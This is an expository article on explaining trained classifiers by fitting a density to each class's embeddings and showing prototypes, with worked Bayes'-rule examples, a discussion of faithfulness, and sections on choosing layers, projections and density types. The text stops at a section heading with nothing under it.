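# Explaining classifiers with prototypes and class-conditional density models

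## How a likelihood model can explain a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a diagnostic program might sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. Most modern classifiers are built with machine learning. People label many inputs with the correct class, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's parameters until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. Because nobody writes the rules down, even the developers of an accurate classifier may be unable to say why it classified a particular lesion as malignant. One way to explain the decision is to compare the lesion with typical examples of each class and use a probability model of each class to calculate which one it fits better.

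### Embeddings and explanation by example

The target classifier is the trained program whose decisions need explaining. It is usually a neural network, which computes its output in stages called layers. The first layer turns the raw input (for a photograph, the brightness of every pixel) into a list of numbers. Each later layer turns the previous layer's list into a new one, and the last layer produces one score per class. The classifier chooses the class with the highest score. An input's embedding at a layer is the list of numbers that the layer computes for that input.

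An embedding can be treated as a position. Just as two numbers give a point on a map, five hundred numbers give a point in a space that nobody can draw, but where distances are just as easy to calculate. Training tends to gather the inputs of one class into one region of that space. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) plots a network's final embeddings for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, in two dimensions, and the ten classes are clearly separated.

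A post-hoc explanation is made after training, without changing the target classifier. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) points out that such explanations are attractive in practice because they don't reduce accuracy, but that they often don't reveal how the model works. One kind he lists is explanation by example, for instance that a tumour is classified as malignant because, to the model, it "looks a lot like these ...".

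People learn and argue from examples, as doctors do when they justify a treatment by citing earlier cases. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys the psychology behind this and cites user studies in which people found similar examples more convincing than other forms of explanation. Examples also have a practical advantage, because a person can interpret a photograph but not five hundred coordinates. Still, being convincing is a weak reason to use examples, because people can misread them. The paper describes a viewer who sees two objects that are both red and round and concludes that the model relied on colour, when it relied on shape.

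The explanation uses prototypes, which are representative points of a class. A prototype can be a real example or a centre, such as the average of many embeddings. No actual photograph sits exactly at an average, so the analyst shows the real example closest to it. Researchers are still developing post-hoc explanations of this sort. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and Janusz, 2025) adds prototypes to already trained image classifiers without changing their architecture, and *ProDG* (2026) pursues a data-free version.

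### The procedure in five steps

An analyst who has access to a trained classifier and a stock of inputs can build a likelihood-based explanation as follows.

1. Choose a representation. The analyst decides which numbers will stand for an input. Raw pixels are possible, but distances between them describe the data and reveal little about the network, so the usual choice is the embedding at some layer. Call these numbers z.
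2. Collect examples of each class. They normally come from the training data. The analyst can sort them by their true class or by the class that the target classifier gave them. The second way suits an explanation of the classifier better, since its mistakes need explaining too.
3. Fit a density to each class. A density is a formula that returns a high value where examples of the class lie thick and a low value where they are rare. The simplest kind needs only the average position of the examples and a description of their spread.
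4. Compare the densities at the new input. The analyst runs the target classifier on the input, reads off z, and evaluates each class's formula there. The class with the highest value wins, after an adjustment if some classes are more common than others.
5. Show the prototypes behind the winning class. For contrast, the user can also see the prototypes of the runner-up.

The explanation model consists of the fitted densities and the rule for comparing them. If it picks a different class than the target classifier, its prototypes are not useful as an explanation, because they would justify a decision that the target classifier did not make.

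In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) apply these steps to image networks. Their z measures how much each internal unit contributed to the output. They fit one density per class, match a new input to the class under which it is most likely, and illustrate each centre with the closest training sample. Lee and colleagues had earlier fitted class densities to a network's embeddings to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data.

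### Density, likelihood and Bayes' rule

Because z is continuous, the probability that it equals exactly 1.2, or any other single value, is zero. We therefore use a density, which gives probability per unit of length. The area under the density curve between two points is the probability that z falls between them. The density of z for class c, written p(z|c), is called the class-conditional density.

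Once a new input has fixed z, the same number goes by another name. It is the likelihood of class c, and it measures how well c accounts for an input at this spot. A likelihood is not the probability of the class. The likelihoods of A and B need not add up to one, and a density can even exceed one where examples lie close together. The step from likelihoods to class probabilities is Bayes' rule:

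p(c|z) = p(z|c) p(c) / p(z)

Here p(c) is the prior, the probability of class c before anyone has examined the input; in practice it is the share of inputs that belong to c. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of c once z is known. The denominator p(z) is the sum of p(z|c) p(c) over all the classes. It has the same value whichever class is under consideration, so it cannot change which class comes first, and the analyst can leave it out. Natural logarithms keep the order of the classes and turn the remaining product into a sum. The assignment rule is then

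assigned class = argmax over c of [log p(z|c) + log p(c)]

where "argmax over c" means the class for which the bracket is largest.

With two classes, A and B, the rule comes down to the sign of one sum:

log [p(A|z) / p(B|z)] = [log p(z|A) − log p(z|B)] + [log p(A) − log p(B)]

The first bracket on the right is the log-likelihood ratio, which contains everything this particular input contributes to the decision. The second bracket depends only on how common the classes are. If the sum is positive, the classifier chooses A. Ng and Jordan write the decision rule of naive Bayes in this form in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*. Naive Bayes is a classic method that treats the features of an input as independent of one another within each class.

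The analyst can drop the prior when all classes are equally common, because log p(c) is then the same for every class and has no effect on the comparison. Many methods drop it without comment. Dreyer and colleagues compare log-likelihoods alone, and Lee and colleagues assign each input to the nearest class centre, which they note amounts to assuming a uniform prior. Dropping the prior can also be reasonable when the classes are unequal, if the user only wants to know which examples the input resembles, since resemblance doesn't depend on how common a class is. But a target classifier trained on unequal classes has probably learned their frequencies. An explanation model without a prior will then tend to disagree with the classifier on borderline inputs, where the log-likelihood ratio is small enough for the prior to change the result.

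### An example on one axis

Suppose the representation is a single number, z. In both classes it follows a normal distribution with variance 1, but the mean is 0 for class A and 3 for class B. A new input has z = 1.2, and the target classifier has put it in class A.

The log of a normal density with variance 1 is a constant minus half the squared distance from the mean. The input is 1.2 away from the centre of A and 1.8 away from the centre of B, so the two log-likelihoods are the constant minus 0.72 and the same constant minus 1.62. The constant cancels in the subtraction:

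log p(z|A) − log p(z|B) = 1.62 − 0.72 = 0.9

Raising e to the power 0.9 gives 2.46, so the input is about two and a half times as likely under A as under B. With equal priors the posterior probability of A is 2.46 / (2.46 + 1), or 71 per cent. The user would see two small rows of pictures, the real examples nearest to 0 and those nearest to 3, with a sentence such as this:

> The classifier assigned this input to A. The input resembles these A examples more than those B examples. It is about 2.5 times as likely among A as among B, so if both classes are equally common, the probability that it belongs to A is 71 per cent.

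The 71 per cent comes from the explanation model. The target classifier's own score for the same input might be 55 or 99.9 per cent, so a user who reads 71 per cent as the classifier's score has misread the explanation. The figure also depends on the prior. If B is three times as common as A, the second bracket of the sum is log(1/3), or about −1.1, and the total becomes −0.2. The explanation model then switches to B and gives A 45 per cent, even though the input still resembles the A examples more.

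An input can also have a large ratio in favour of a class it fits poorly. For these two curves, the log-likelihood ratio at any z is 4.5 − 3z. An input at −6 therefore scores 22.5 in favour of A, although it lies six standard deviations from A's centre and a typical set of A examples would contain nothing like it. The ratio is large only because B fits the input even worse. To catch such cases, the analyst has to check typicality, which is the height of A's density at that input.

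### The explanation model as a second classifier

The explanation model is itself a classifier, since it accepts any input and returns a class. It is generative, whereas the classifier it explains is usually discriminative, as most neural-network classifiers are. In Ng and Jordan's standard distinction, a generative classifier models how inputs and classes occur together, for instance through p(z|c) and p(c), and chooses a class by Bayes' rule. A discriminative classifier models p(c|z) directly or simply learns a map from inputs to classes.

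In the one-axis example, the target classifier could be a single rule that outputs A if z is below 1.5 and B otherwise. With equal priors, the explanation model assigns every input the same class as this rule, because 4.5 − 3z changes sign at 1.5. But the rule uses no examples, averages or measure of spread, so the sentence about resemblance describes a calculation that the target classifier never performed. The harm here is slight, because both models depend only on z and both switch class when z crosses 1.5. If the target classifier depended instead on another measurement that rises and falls with z in the data, the explanation would read the same but would direct the user to the wrong property of the input.

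Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes how a model can imitate a classifier's predictions but give a false reason for them. Most programs that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, and do not use race explicitly. Because both correlate with race in the data, a second model could use race to imitate the predictions fairly well. Its explanation would be that the program predicts an arrest because the person is black, which would be false. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this error with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race, but the fitted model could not establish whether it did. Rudin would rather call such models "summaries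 of predictions" than explanations.

Density models have their own version of this problem. A density describes everything the representation records about the examples, including features the target classifier ignores. If most of the A photographs have a dark border, the density for A will include the border, and a new photograph with a dark border will get a higher likelihood under A even if the target classifier gives borders no weight. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) provides evidence that generative and discriminative classifiers rely on different features of the same data. In one test, the classifiers had to tell blond from non-blond hair in a collection of celebrity photographs with very few blond men, so a classifier could do well on most photographs by detecting men. On ordinary test photographs, the standard discriminative network scored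 92.4 per cent and the generative classifier 91.2. On the group of photographs where each did worst, the discriminative network scored 50.5 per cent and the generative classifier 69.4. This result favours generative classifiers, but it also counts against using one to explain a discriminative network. It applies only in part to the five-step procedure, because Li and colleagues trained their generative models from scratch on the photographs, whereas the procedure fits its densities to numbers that the target classifier has computed.

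Fitting the densities to the classifier's embeddings narrows the gap between the two models, because they then share every calculation up to the chosen layer. A feature that the network has discarded by that point cannot enter the densities. Lee and colleagues note that applying Bayes' rule to normal densities with a shared covariance gives posteriors of the same form as a network's usual final layer. They found that the resulting classifier matched the network's accuracy on image datasets including CIFAR-10. But the weights can still differ, and two classifiers with equal accuracy can err on different inputs. Ng and Jordan studied pairs of models that share a form and differ only in how they are fitted. With unlimited data, the discriminative model's error is at least as low as the generative model's, but the generative model can get close to its own limit with far fewer examples. This suggests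 that the two ways of fitting do not generally produce the same rule from the same data.

In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) fit simple example-based classifiers to the embeddings of a trained language model, such as one that predicts by a vote of the nearest training examples. These classifiers perform about as well as the original network in most of their tests. Su et al. write that the examples faithfully explain the simple classifier but not the network, so they let the simple classifier make the decision. This solution requires replacing the target classifier, which a post-hoc explanation leaves in place.

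Rudin also argues that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the original model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability (2024)* accepts this but argues that such explanations can still be useful, because scientific models also simplify what they describe and still yield understanding as long as their users know where the simplification is inaccurate. This seems right, but finding those inaccuracies is demanding. For a likelihood explanation, it means measuring agreement, the share of inputs on which the explanation model and the target classifier give the same class, and then faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation reflects what the target classifier computes. Faithfulness is much harder to measure, and high agreement does not establish it.

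## The space in which examples are compared: layers, pooling and projections

A density can describe only the numbers it is fitted to, so the choice of z, the list of numbers that represents an input, limits how faithful the explanation can be. To explain a bird classifier, an analyst could use the pixels of the photographs, the embedding at an early or late layer, several layers at once, or the embeddings of a different network. The analyst then usually has to shorten the list, because a few dozen examples per class are too few to estimate a density over hundreds of numbers.

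### Raw inputs and unrelated encoders

Densities over raw pixels depend on the photographs and on how the analyst sorts them into classes. Replacing all the network's weights with random numbers would not change the distance between any two photographs or the list of most similar examples. Word counts have the same weakness for text classifiers. Two reviews that share most of their words are close together, even if the classifier puts them in opposite classes because one contains "not".

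Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, test for this problem by ranking the training examples by similarity to a new input, once using the trained network and once using a copy with random weights, and correlating the two rankings. If the similarities depend on what the network has learned, the correlation should be near zero. It was close to zero for distances in the last hidden layer, but it is always one for raw inputs. A more basic requirement is that the most similar example should belong to the class the network predicted. Raw distances met this requirement in 62 per cent of cases on average, compared with 88 per cent for the last layer.

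Sorting the examples by the network's own predictions gives the pixel densities some information about the network, namely which photographs lead to which decisions. The densities still contain nothing about what the network computed for any one photograph.

If an encoder (a network that turns inputs into embeddings) has no connection with the target classifier, its embeddings don't depend on that classifier, and the randomisation test would again give a correlation of one. Two birds might be neighbours in the encoder's space because both sit on snow, even if the target classifier ignores snow. Analysts may still want to use such an encoder, especially a vision-language one, because it places pictures and sentences in the same space. A group of examples can then come with a caption, which may make the result easy to read.

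*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) uses an outside encoder while keeping the explanation connected to the classifier. The method first aligns the classifier's embedding space with the encoder's. It then converts a piece of text into a direction in the classifier's space and measures how much the classifier's score for a class changes when the embedding moves that way. Only text with a strong effect on the score counts as faithful. With prototypes, the analyst could more simply calculate the likelihoods in the target classifier's embedding space and use the outside encoder only to caption the examples afterwards.

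### Early layers, late layers and several at once

An early embedding of a bird photograph still contains information about colours, edges and positions. A density fitted to early embeddings depends on all of this information, even though later layers may discard much of it, such as the shape of a branch in the background. Only one linear step separates the last embedding from the class scores, so a density fitted there and the classifier's decision can differ less in what they depend on.

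In the last embedding, training can gather a class so tightly that prototypes no longer show its variety, as Vasconcellos, Tavora and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable prototype-based image classification using adaptive feature extractors in medical images*. Two visibly different forms of a disease can end up in almost the same place. The paper's solution is to retrain the network so that groups within a class stay separate. This makes sense when building a new classifier, but anyone explaining an existing one would end up explaining a different network.

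Joining the embeddings of all layers into one vector restores some of the variety. Hanawa and colleagues merged the classes of several datasets into two random groups, so that cats and frogs might share a label, and checked whether the most similar example to a cat was another cat. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, succeeded in 74 per cent of cases with all hidden layers and in 64 per cent with only the last one. But the joined layers failed the randomisation test, with distances in the trained and random networks having a correlation above 0.7 on two of the datasets. This is probably because early layers give similar outputs for similar inputs even when their weights are random, so they carry the geometry of the raw data into the comparison.

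For a network trained on the task, the last embedding is a sensible default. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 tests in which a simple linear classifier predicted classes from one internal representation. When they applied a general-purpose image network to images unlike its training data, the middle layers did best. After they trained the network further on those images, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers. Lee and colleagues originally combined several layers when they fitted normal densities to embeddings, but researchers who use this method now rely on the last embedding alone, according to Müller and Hein (2025) in *Mahalanobis++*.

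### Pooling over positions

An image network usually keeps track of where things are until close to the end. In ResNet34, a standard convolutional network, the last block of layers returns a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 512 numbers at each. Average pooling replaces these 49 vectors, h₁ to h₄₉, with their mean, z. The final layer then scores class j by taking the dot product of z with a weight vector cⱼ. Leaving aside any constant term, the score is

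z · cⱼ = (1/49) × (h₁ · cⱼ + h₂ · cⱼ + … + h₄₉ · cⱼ)

Scoring the average gives the same result as averaging the 49 scores, so pooling removes nothing that the final layer uses. But it does remove the positions, so the explanation can no longer show which part of the bird resembles which part of a prototype.

In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) start from this identity, which lets us read each weight vector as a built-in prototype, with the dot product as the measure of similarity. To test whether these are good prototypes, they trained ResNet34 on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of ten kinds of object (STL10) and photographs of 200 bird species (CUB-200). They compared the weight vectors with centroids found by k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups and represents each group by its average.

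The weight vectors aligned poorly with their own classes. On CUB-200, the average cosine between a weight vector and the embeddings of its class was 0.51, or an angle of about 59 degrees. With a single centroid per class, the cosine was 0.93, or about 22 degrees. A weight vector only has to put its class on the correct side of a boundary, which it can do without pointing at the middle of the class. The real photograph nearest to the weight vector may therefore be a poor example of the species.

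However, the network itself multiplies by the weight vectors, whereas the analyst calculates the centroids from the data. The cosines show that centroids represent the class better, but do not show whether they represent the network better. The centroids are also less distinctive, since their average cosine with the embeddings of other bird species was 0.47, compared with 0.00 for the weight vectors.

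Boubekki and Clemmensen then replaced the final layer with classifiers based on centroids, using five per class for MNIST and STL10 and ten for CUB-200. The simplest version gives an image the class of the centroid nearest to its pooled embedding. The second skips pooling, matches each position on the last block's grid to its nearest centroid, and chooses the class matched to the most positions. The third also uses the two preceding blocks, which have finer grids. It enlarges the coarser grids to match the finest, joins the vectors at each position, and chooses the class in the same way.

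| Test accuracy, per cent | MNIST | STL10 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99.4 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| Centroids on the pooled embedding | 99.4 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| Clusters on the last block's grid | 99.4 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| Clusters on the last three blocks | 98.5 | 77.9 | 52.8 |

The explanation becomes more detailed with each row down the table. The pooled version can only show whole photographs. The version that uses the last block's grid divides the photograph into coarse regions and shows a similar region for each, and the third version draws the regions more finely. The more detailed versions match the classifier less closely. The paper's abstract describes the loss of accuracy as slight, which is fair for the digits but not for the birds.

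These figures measure accuracy against the true labels, but they also set a minimum for disagreement with the network. The network is right on 79.1 per cent of the birds and the three-block version on 52.8 per cent, so the two must give different answers on at least 26.3 per cent. For those birds, the most detailed explanation would justify a species that the network did not choose. The minimum for the pooled centroids is only 0.5 per cent, but the actual disagreement could be much higher because the two classifiers may make their mistakes on different birds.

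The three-block version may lose some accuracy because of how it weights the blocks. Before joining the vectors, the method divides each one by its length and again by its number of entries. The three blocks of ResNet34 have 128, 256 and 512 entries per position, so the shallowest block's vector is four times as long as the deepest block's and can contribute sixteen times as much to a squared distance. A weighting that favoured the deepest block might recover some of the lost accuracy.

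Detail can also mislead. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023), which introduced the centroid method as KMEx, shows some prototypes for parts of bird photographs that contain background, and concludes that the network has learned to exploit it. The clusters alone don't establish this, since the grid may record background that the final layer gives almost no weight. The dot products of the features at those positions with the final layer's weight vectors would be better evidence.

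### Normalising and centring

Embeddings differ in length as well as direction, and a few very long ones can distort a comparison. Hanawa and colleagues found that several similarity measures based on dot products failed for this reason. The measures repeatedly ranked the same few training examples as most similar, regardless of the new input's class, because those examples had unusually long vectors.

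Embedding length also causes problems for density models. Müller and Hein examined the common model that gives each class a normal density and all classes the same covariance. If this model were correct, lengths within a class would hardly vary, because random variations largely average out over hundreds of dimensions. In SwinV2, a strong image network, lengths varied widely both within and between classes, so they divided each embedding by its length before fitting. Their measure of how far the classes depart from a shared spread fell from 0.26 to 0.12. For a vision transformer trained with a different recipe, it was 0.05 both before and after, so it makes sense to check the lengths before deciding whether to normalize.

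Whether this step removes something the classifier uses depends on the final layer. If the layer has no constant terms, dividing z by its length divides all the class scores by the same number, so the predicted class stays the same. Only the size of its lead over the other classes is lost, along with some information about the network's confidence. If the layer has constant terms, as most do, the predicted class can change.

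Centring means subtracting the average of all the training embeddings. It moves every point by the same amount, so it does not change the distances between them or a likelihood ratio based on normal densities. It does affect cosines, and principal component analysis requires it. Centring should come after the division by length, because dividing a centred vector by its length no longer scales all the class scores by the same factor. The settings for every step have to come from the training examples and stay fixed for new inputs.

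### The number of dimensions and the number of examples

A normal density in several dimensions needs a mean and a covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and a number for how each pair of coordinates varies together. The matrix is symmetric, so in d dimensions it has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. With ResNet34's 512 dimensions, that is 131,328 entries for each class. CUB-200 has about 30 training images per class, which supply 30 × 512 = 15,360 numbers for estimating them.

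The resulting covariance estimate is unusable because 30 points span at most 29 directions once their mean is subtracted. The estimated variance in the other 483 directions is exactly zero. This makes the matrix singular, meaning it has no inverse, which the formula for a normal density requires. Each species' estimated distribution is confined to a flat subspace, and a new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all 200 of these subspaces, so there are no likelihoods to compare.

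One remedy is to pool the examples of all classes and estimate a single shared covariance. About 6,000 images and 200 class means give up to 5,800 independent deviations, enough to span 512 dimensions. This assumes that every species varies in the same way.

Another is shrinkage, which adds a constant λ to every variance in the matrix and so guarantees an inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use it for language models, whose embeddings have several thousand dimensions. As λ grows, the covariance matters less, and the result approaches a comparison of plain distances to the class centres. The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the embedding. In their Llama model the average variance per dimension was about 0.01, and in their Gemma model it was between 4,000 and 7,000. Setting λ to 1 would far outweigh the covariance in the Llama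 model and have almost no effect in the Gemma model, so they express λ as a multiple of the average variance.

The analyst can also project the embedding onto fewer dimensions, though choosing them is difficult. In ten dimensions, the covariance has only 55 distinct entries, which can be estimated roughly from 30 images.

### What each projection keeps and discards

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the examples of all classes together vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The analyst keeps the first few of these directions, called components. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) keeps enough components to account for at least 95 per cent of the variance before measuring distances that depend on the covariance. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) applies PCA to the vectors at every grid position of an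 image network before grouping them with k-means. PCA does not use class labels, so it can discard the information that separates the classes.

Suppose z has two coordinates and the classes A and B are equally common. The horizontal coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 10 in both classes. The vertical coordinate has standard deviation 1, with mean −2 in A and +2 in B. Over both classes together, the horizontal variance is 100 and the vertical variance is 5, of which 1 comes from the spread within each class and 4 from the distance between the means. The horizontal direction accounts for 100/105, or 95.2 per cent, of the total, so a rule of keeping 95 per cent would keep only that direction. But A and B have the same distribution along it, so the log-likelihood ratio after the projection is zero for every input. The vertical coordinate has under 5 per cent of the variance, yet using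 it alone would classify 98 per cent of inputs correctly. For example, an input with vertical coordinate 1 is about 55 times as likely under B as under A, but the projection makes it equally likely under both.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two features of its input, one simple and one complex. The network learned both perfectly and computed both outputs from the same last embedding, yet the simple feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in that embedding and the complex one for about 5 per cent. The top principal components showed clear clusters for the simple feature and no visible influence of the complex one. Prototypes chosen in those components would therefore represent only one of the network's two outputs.

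Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) does use the labels. It looks for the directions in which the class means lie far apart relative to the spread within the classes. For two classes the direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B)

where Σ is the covariance within the classes and μ_A and μ_B are the class means. In the example above this is the vertical axis. With C classes, LDA yields at most C − 1 directions. It discards most of the variety within each class, so an input that is odd in some discarded direction will look typical. It also needs the inverse of Σ, which brings back the shortage of examples, and with few examples it can find directions that separate the training data by chance. (Probabilistic LDA develops the same idea into a full density model.)

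A direction that separates the classes well does not necessarily influence the model's output. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for detecting a concept, such as positive sentiment, with directions that change the model's output when added to its embedding. In all three of their language models, and for both concepts they tested this way, the best direction for detection differed from the best direction for changing the output. The latter was closer to the difference between the class means than the best detection direction was.

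At the last embedding, the analyst can instead use the network's own weights to choose a projection. Which class wins depends only on the differences between the classes' weight vectors. For two classes, this is the single direction c_A − c_B. For the 200 bird species, the differences span at most 199 of the 512 dimensions, so projecting onto them removes at least 313 dimensions without changing which class wins. A covariance in 199 dimensions still has 19,900 entries, however, so the analyst would also need a shared covariance or shrinkage. Dreyer and colleagues address the same problem differently, using unit contributions, known as relevance scores, as z.

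A random projection multiplies the embedding by a matrix of random numbers. It uses neither the labels nor the data, so it cannot overfit a small training set, and it roughly preserves distances. With 50 random dimensions, a squared distance typically changes by about 20 per cent, however many dimensions the embedding started with. But the projection gives no direction priority, so stronger variation can hide a weak signal. In the two-dimensional example, projecting onto a line at 45 degrees leaves the class means 2.8 apart with a standard deviation of 7.1, and accuracy falls from 98 to 58 per cent.

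### Two-dimensional maps

Papers often show embeddings as two-dimensional maps, with points coloured by class. UMAP, a popular algorithm for drawing such maps, arranges the points so that near neighbours in the embedding stay close together on the map. The map is useful for spotting groups but unsuitable for fitting densities, even when the classes look well separated, because it has lost information needed to estimate them.

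The centres of 200 classes can all be equally far from one another in 512 dimensions, but no more than three points can be in two dimensions. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) notes that two dimensions cannot meaningfully reproduce such distances, and that methods like UMAP aim to preserve neighbours instead. *ScaleMAP* (2026) reports a test in which UMAP drew three round clusters at the same size, although they had the same number of points and different standard deviations. UMAP also compressed a thin bridge of points between two clusters, which is where the borderline cases would lie. A density fitted to such a map would assign a tight class and a loose class the same variance and would put the boundary between them in the wrong place.

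The islands can also exaggerate how distinct the groups are. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025), UMAP produced qualitatively the same picture for a real single-cell dataset and for an artificial one in which all points were almost equally far apart. Some researchers search for clusters in UMAP maps of five to ten dimensions, which give the points more room, but the algorithm still evens out differences in density. Boubekki and Clemmensen use a UMAP plot of twenty sparrow species more defensibly, to illustrate that the weight vectors lie away from their classes. Their evidence comes from cosines in the full embedding.

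### Choosing a layer and a token in a language model

A language model can act as a classifier if a user asks it, for instance, whether a review is positive or negative. It processes the text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the predicted class is the label word to which it assigns the highest probability as the next token. Every token has an embedding at every layer, so the analyst has to choose a token as well as a layer.

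The last token is usually a good choice, because in these models it is the only one whose embedding can draw on the whole text. Sadeghi and Becker compared it with two ways of pooling, measuring the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The last token scored between 0.957 and 0.983. Scoring every token and keeping the maximum lowered the result in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. Averaging the embeddings lowered it slightly for detecting true statements and made no significant difference for sentiment, perhaps because sentiment is spread over the whole review. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) also found averaging clearly worse in a Gemma model, and found that three different tokens at the boundary between the user's message and the model's reply did about equally well.

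The best layer depends on which token the classifier reads. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier reading the last token of a name relied most on layer 14 of Mistral-7B, and one reading the first token of the model's answer relied most on layer 19. The analyst should therefore search over layers and tokens together.

Much of the research on layers favours the middle of the network. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task, and Odonnat and colleagues put the best depth between 50 and 70 per cent in nine general-purpose language models. But these studies measured how well a layer predicts the true label, while an explanation has to match the model's answer. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) gave language models a few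 solved examples followed by a new case. The embeddings of different classes quickly became separable in the early layers, but the separation lined up with the vectors that the model uses to score the label words only in later layers. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) found the same sequence on three text datasets. Class densities at a middle layer may therefore sort the reviews correctly by using a distinction that the model has not yet turned into an answer, and may never turn into one.

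Even in the last layer, class centroids can disagree with the model's answers. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) assigned each text to the nearest class centroid in the last layer's embedding of the last token. Over ten datasets and six models, this beat methods based on the probabilities of the label words by roughly 20 to 50 per cent. The gain in accuracy is a concern for explanation, because the centroids can only be more accurate than the model where they give a different answer. Those centroids were computed from the true labels. If examples are sorted by the model's own answers instead, the analyst should choose the layer and token at which the densities agree with those answers most often, even if another layer predicts the truth better.

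## Choosing the density: one centre per class, several, or every example

After choosing z, the analyst must choose what kind of density to fit to each class. The simplest kind has one centre and a description of the spread around it. A mixture has a handful of centres per class. A third kind stores every example and adds up their contributions to the likelihood. The choice affects where the explanation model switches from one class to another. It also affects which pictures the user sees, because a density built from 5,000 examples has no obvious prototype, unlike one with a single centre.

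### One Gaussian per class

A Gaussian is another name for a normal density. In d dimensions, the Gaussian for class c has a mean vector μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, and its logarithm is

log p(z|c) = −½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − ½ log det Σ_c − (d/2) log 2π

For each pair of coordinates, Σ_c contains the average product of their deviations from their means. This average is positive if the two coordinates tend to rise together.

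The expression (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c) is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far z lies from the centre relative to the spread of the class. With a single coordinate, it is the squared number of standard deviations. With several, we can rotate the axes to the directions in which the class varies independently, and the squared distance becomes

y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d

where yᵢ is the deviation along direction i and λᵢ is the variance in that direction. If a class has a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, a horizontal step of 5 from the centre adds 0.25 to the squared distance, and a vertical step of 5 adds 25. When every variance is 1, the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance.

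The log det Σ_c term accounts for volume. A widely spread class has the same total probability as a compact one, but over more space, so its density is lower near its centre.

Fitting requires calculating only the mean and covariance of the examples. Statisticians call the whole procedure, including the assignment by Bayes' rule, Gaussian discriminant analysis.

### A shared covariance and the softmax layer

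Suppose every class has the same covariance matrix Σ. When we subtract the log-likelihood of B from that of A, the volume terms and the constants cancel. Multiplying out the two squared distances gives the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z in both, so that cancels too. What remains is

log p(z|A) − log p(z|B) = (μ_A − μ_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ z − ½ (μ_Aᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_A − μ_Bᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_B)

This is linear in z (a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant), so the boundary between two classes is flat. With means 0 and 3 and variance 1, the formula gives 4.5 − 3z, as in the earlier one-axis example.

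The final layer of most neural classifiers is also linear. It computes a score w_cᵀz + b_c for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The log of the ratio between two of these probabilities is (w_A − w_B)ᵀz + (b_A − b_B). A softmax layer therefore gives exactly the posteriors of the Gaussian model if

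w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c + log p(c)

Lee and colleagues derive this match and take it as a reason to think that a trained network's embeddings might be Gaussian. But although Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a softmax posterior, the converse is false. For any overall distribution p(z), Bayes' rule gives class densities that agree with the softmax layer, and most of them are not Gaussian.

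The weights can differ even when the forms match. Suppose the A examples are spread evenly between −5 and 1 on one axis, and an equal number of B examples evenly between 2 and 4. The means are −2 and 3, so the fitted Gaussians put the boundary halfway, at 0.5, and assign one in twelve A examples to B. A softmax layer trained on the same examples can classify them all correctly with a boundary anywhere between 1 and 2, and training pushes it there because each mistake adds to the loss. The boundaries differ because the examples nearest the boundary influence a trained layer most, whereas all examples influence a mean equally.

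An analyst can check the match by comparing w_A − w_B with Σ⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B) for each pair of classes. The check uses differences because adding the same vector to every w_c leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Boubekki and Clemmensen measured wide angles between weight vectors and class embeddings, but these do not rule out a match, because Σ⁻¹μ_c can point in a different direction from μ_c even when the Gaussian model is exactly right.

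### Gaussians fitted to trained networks

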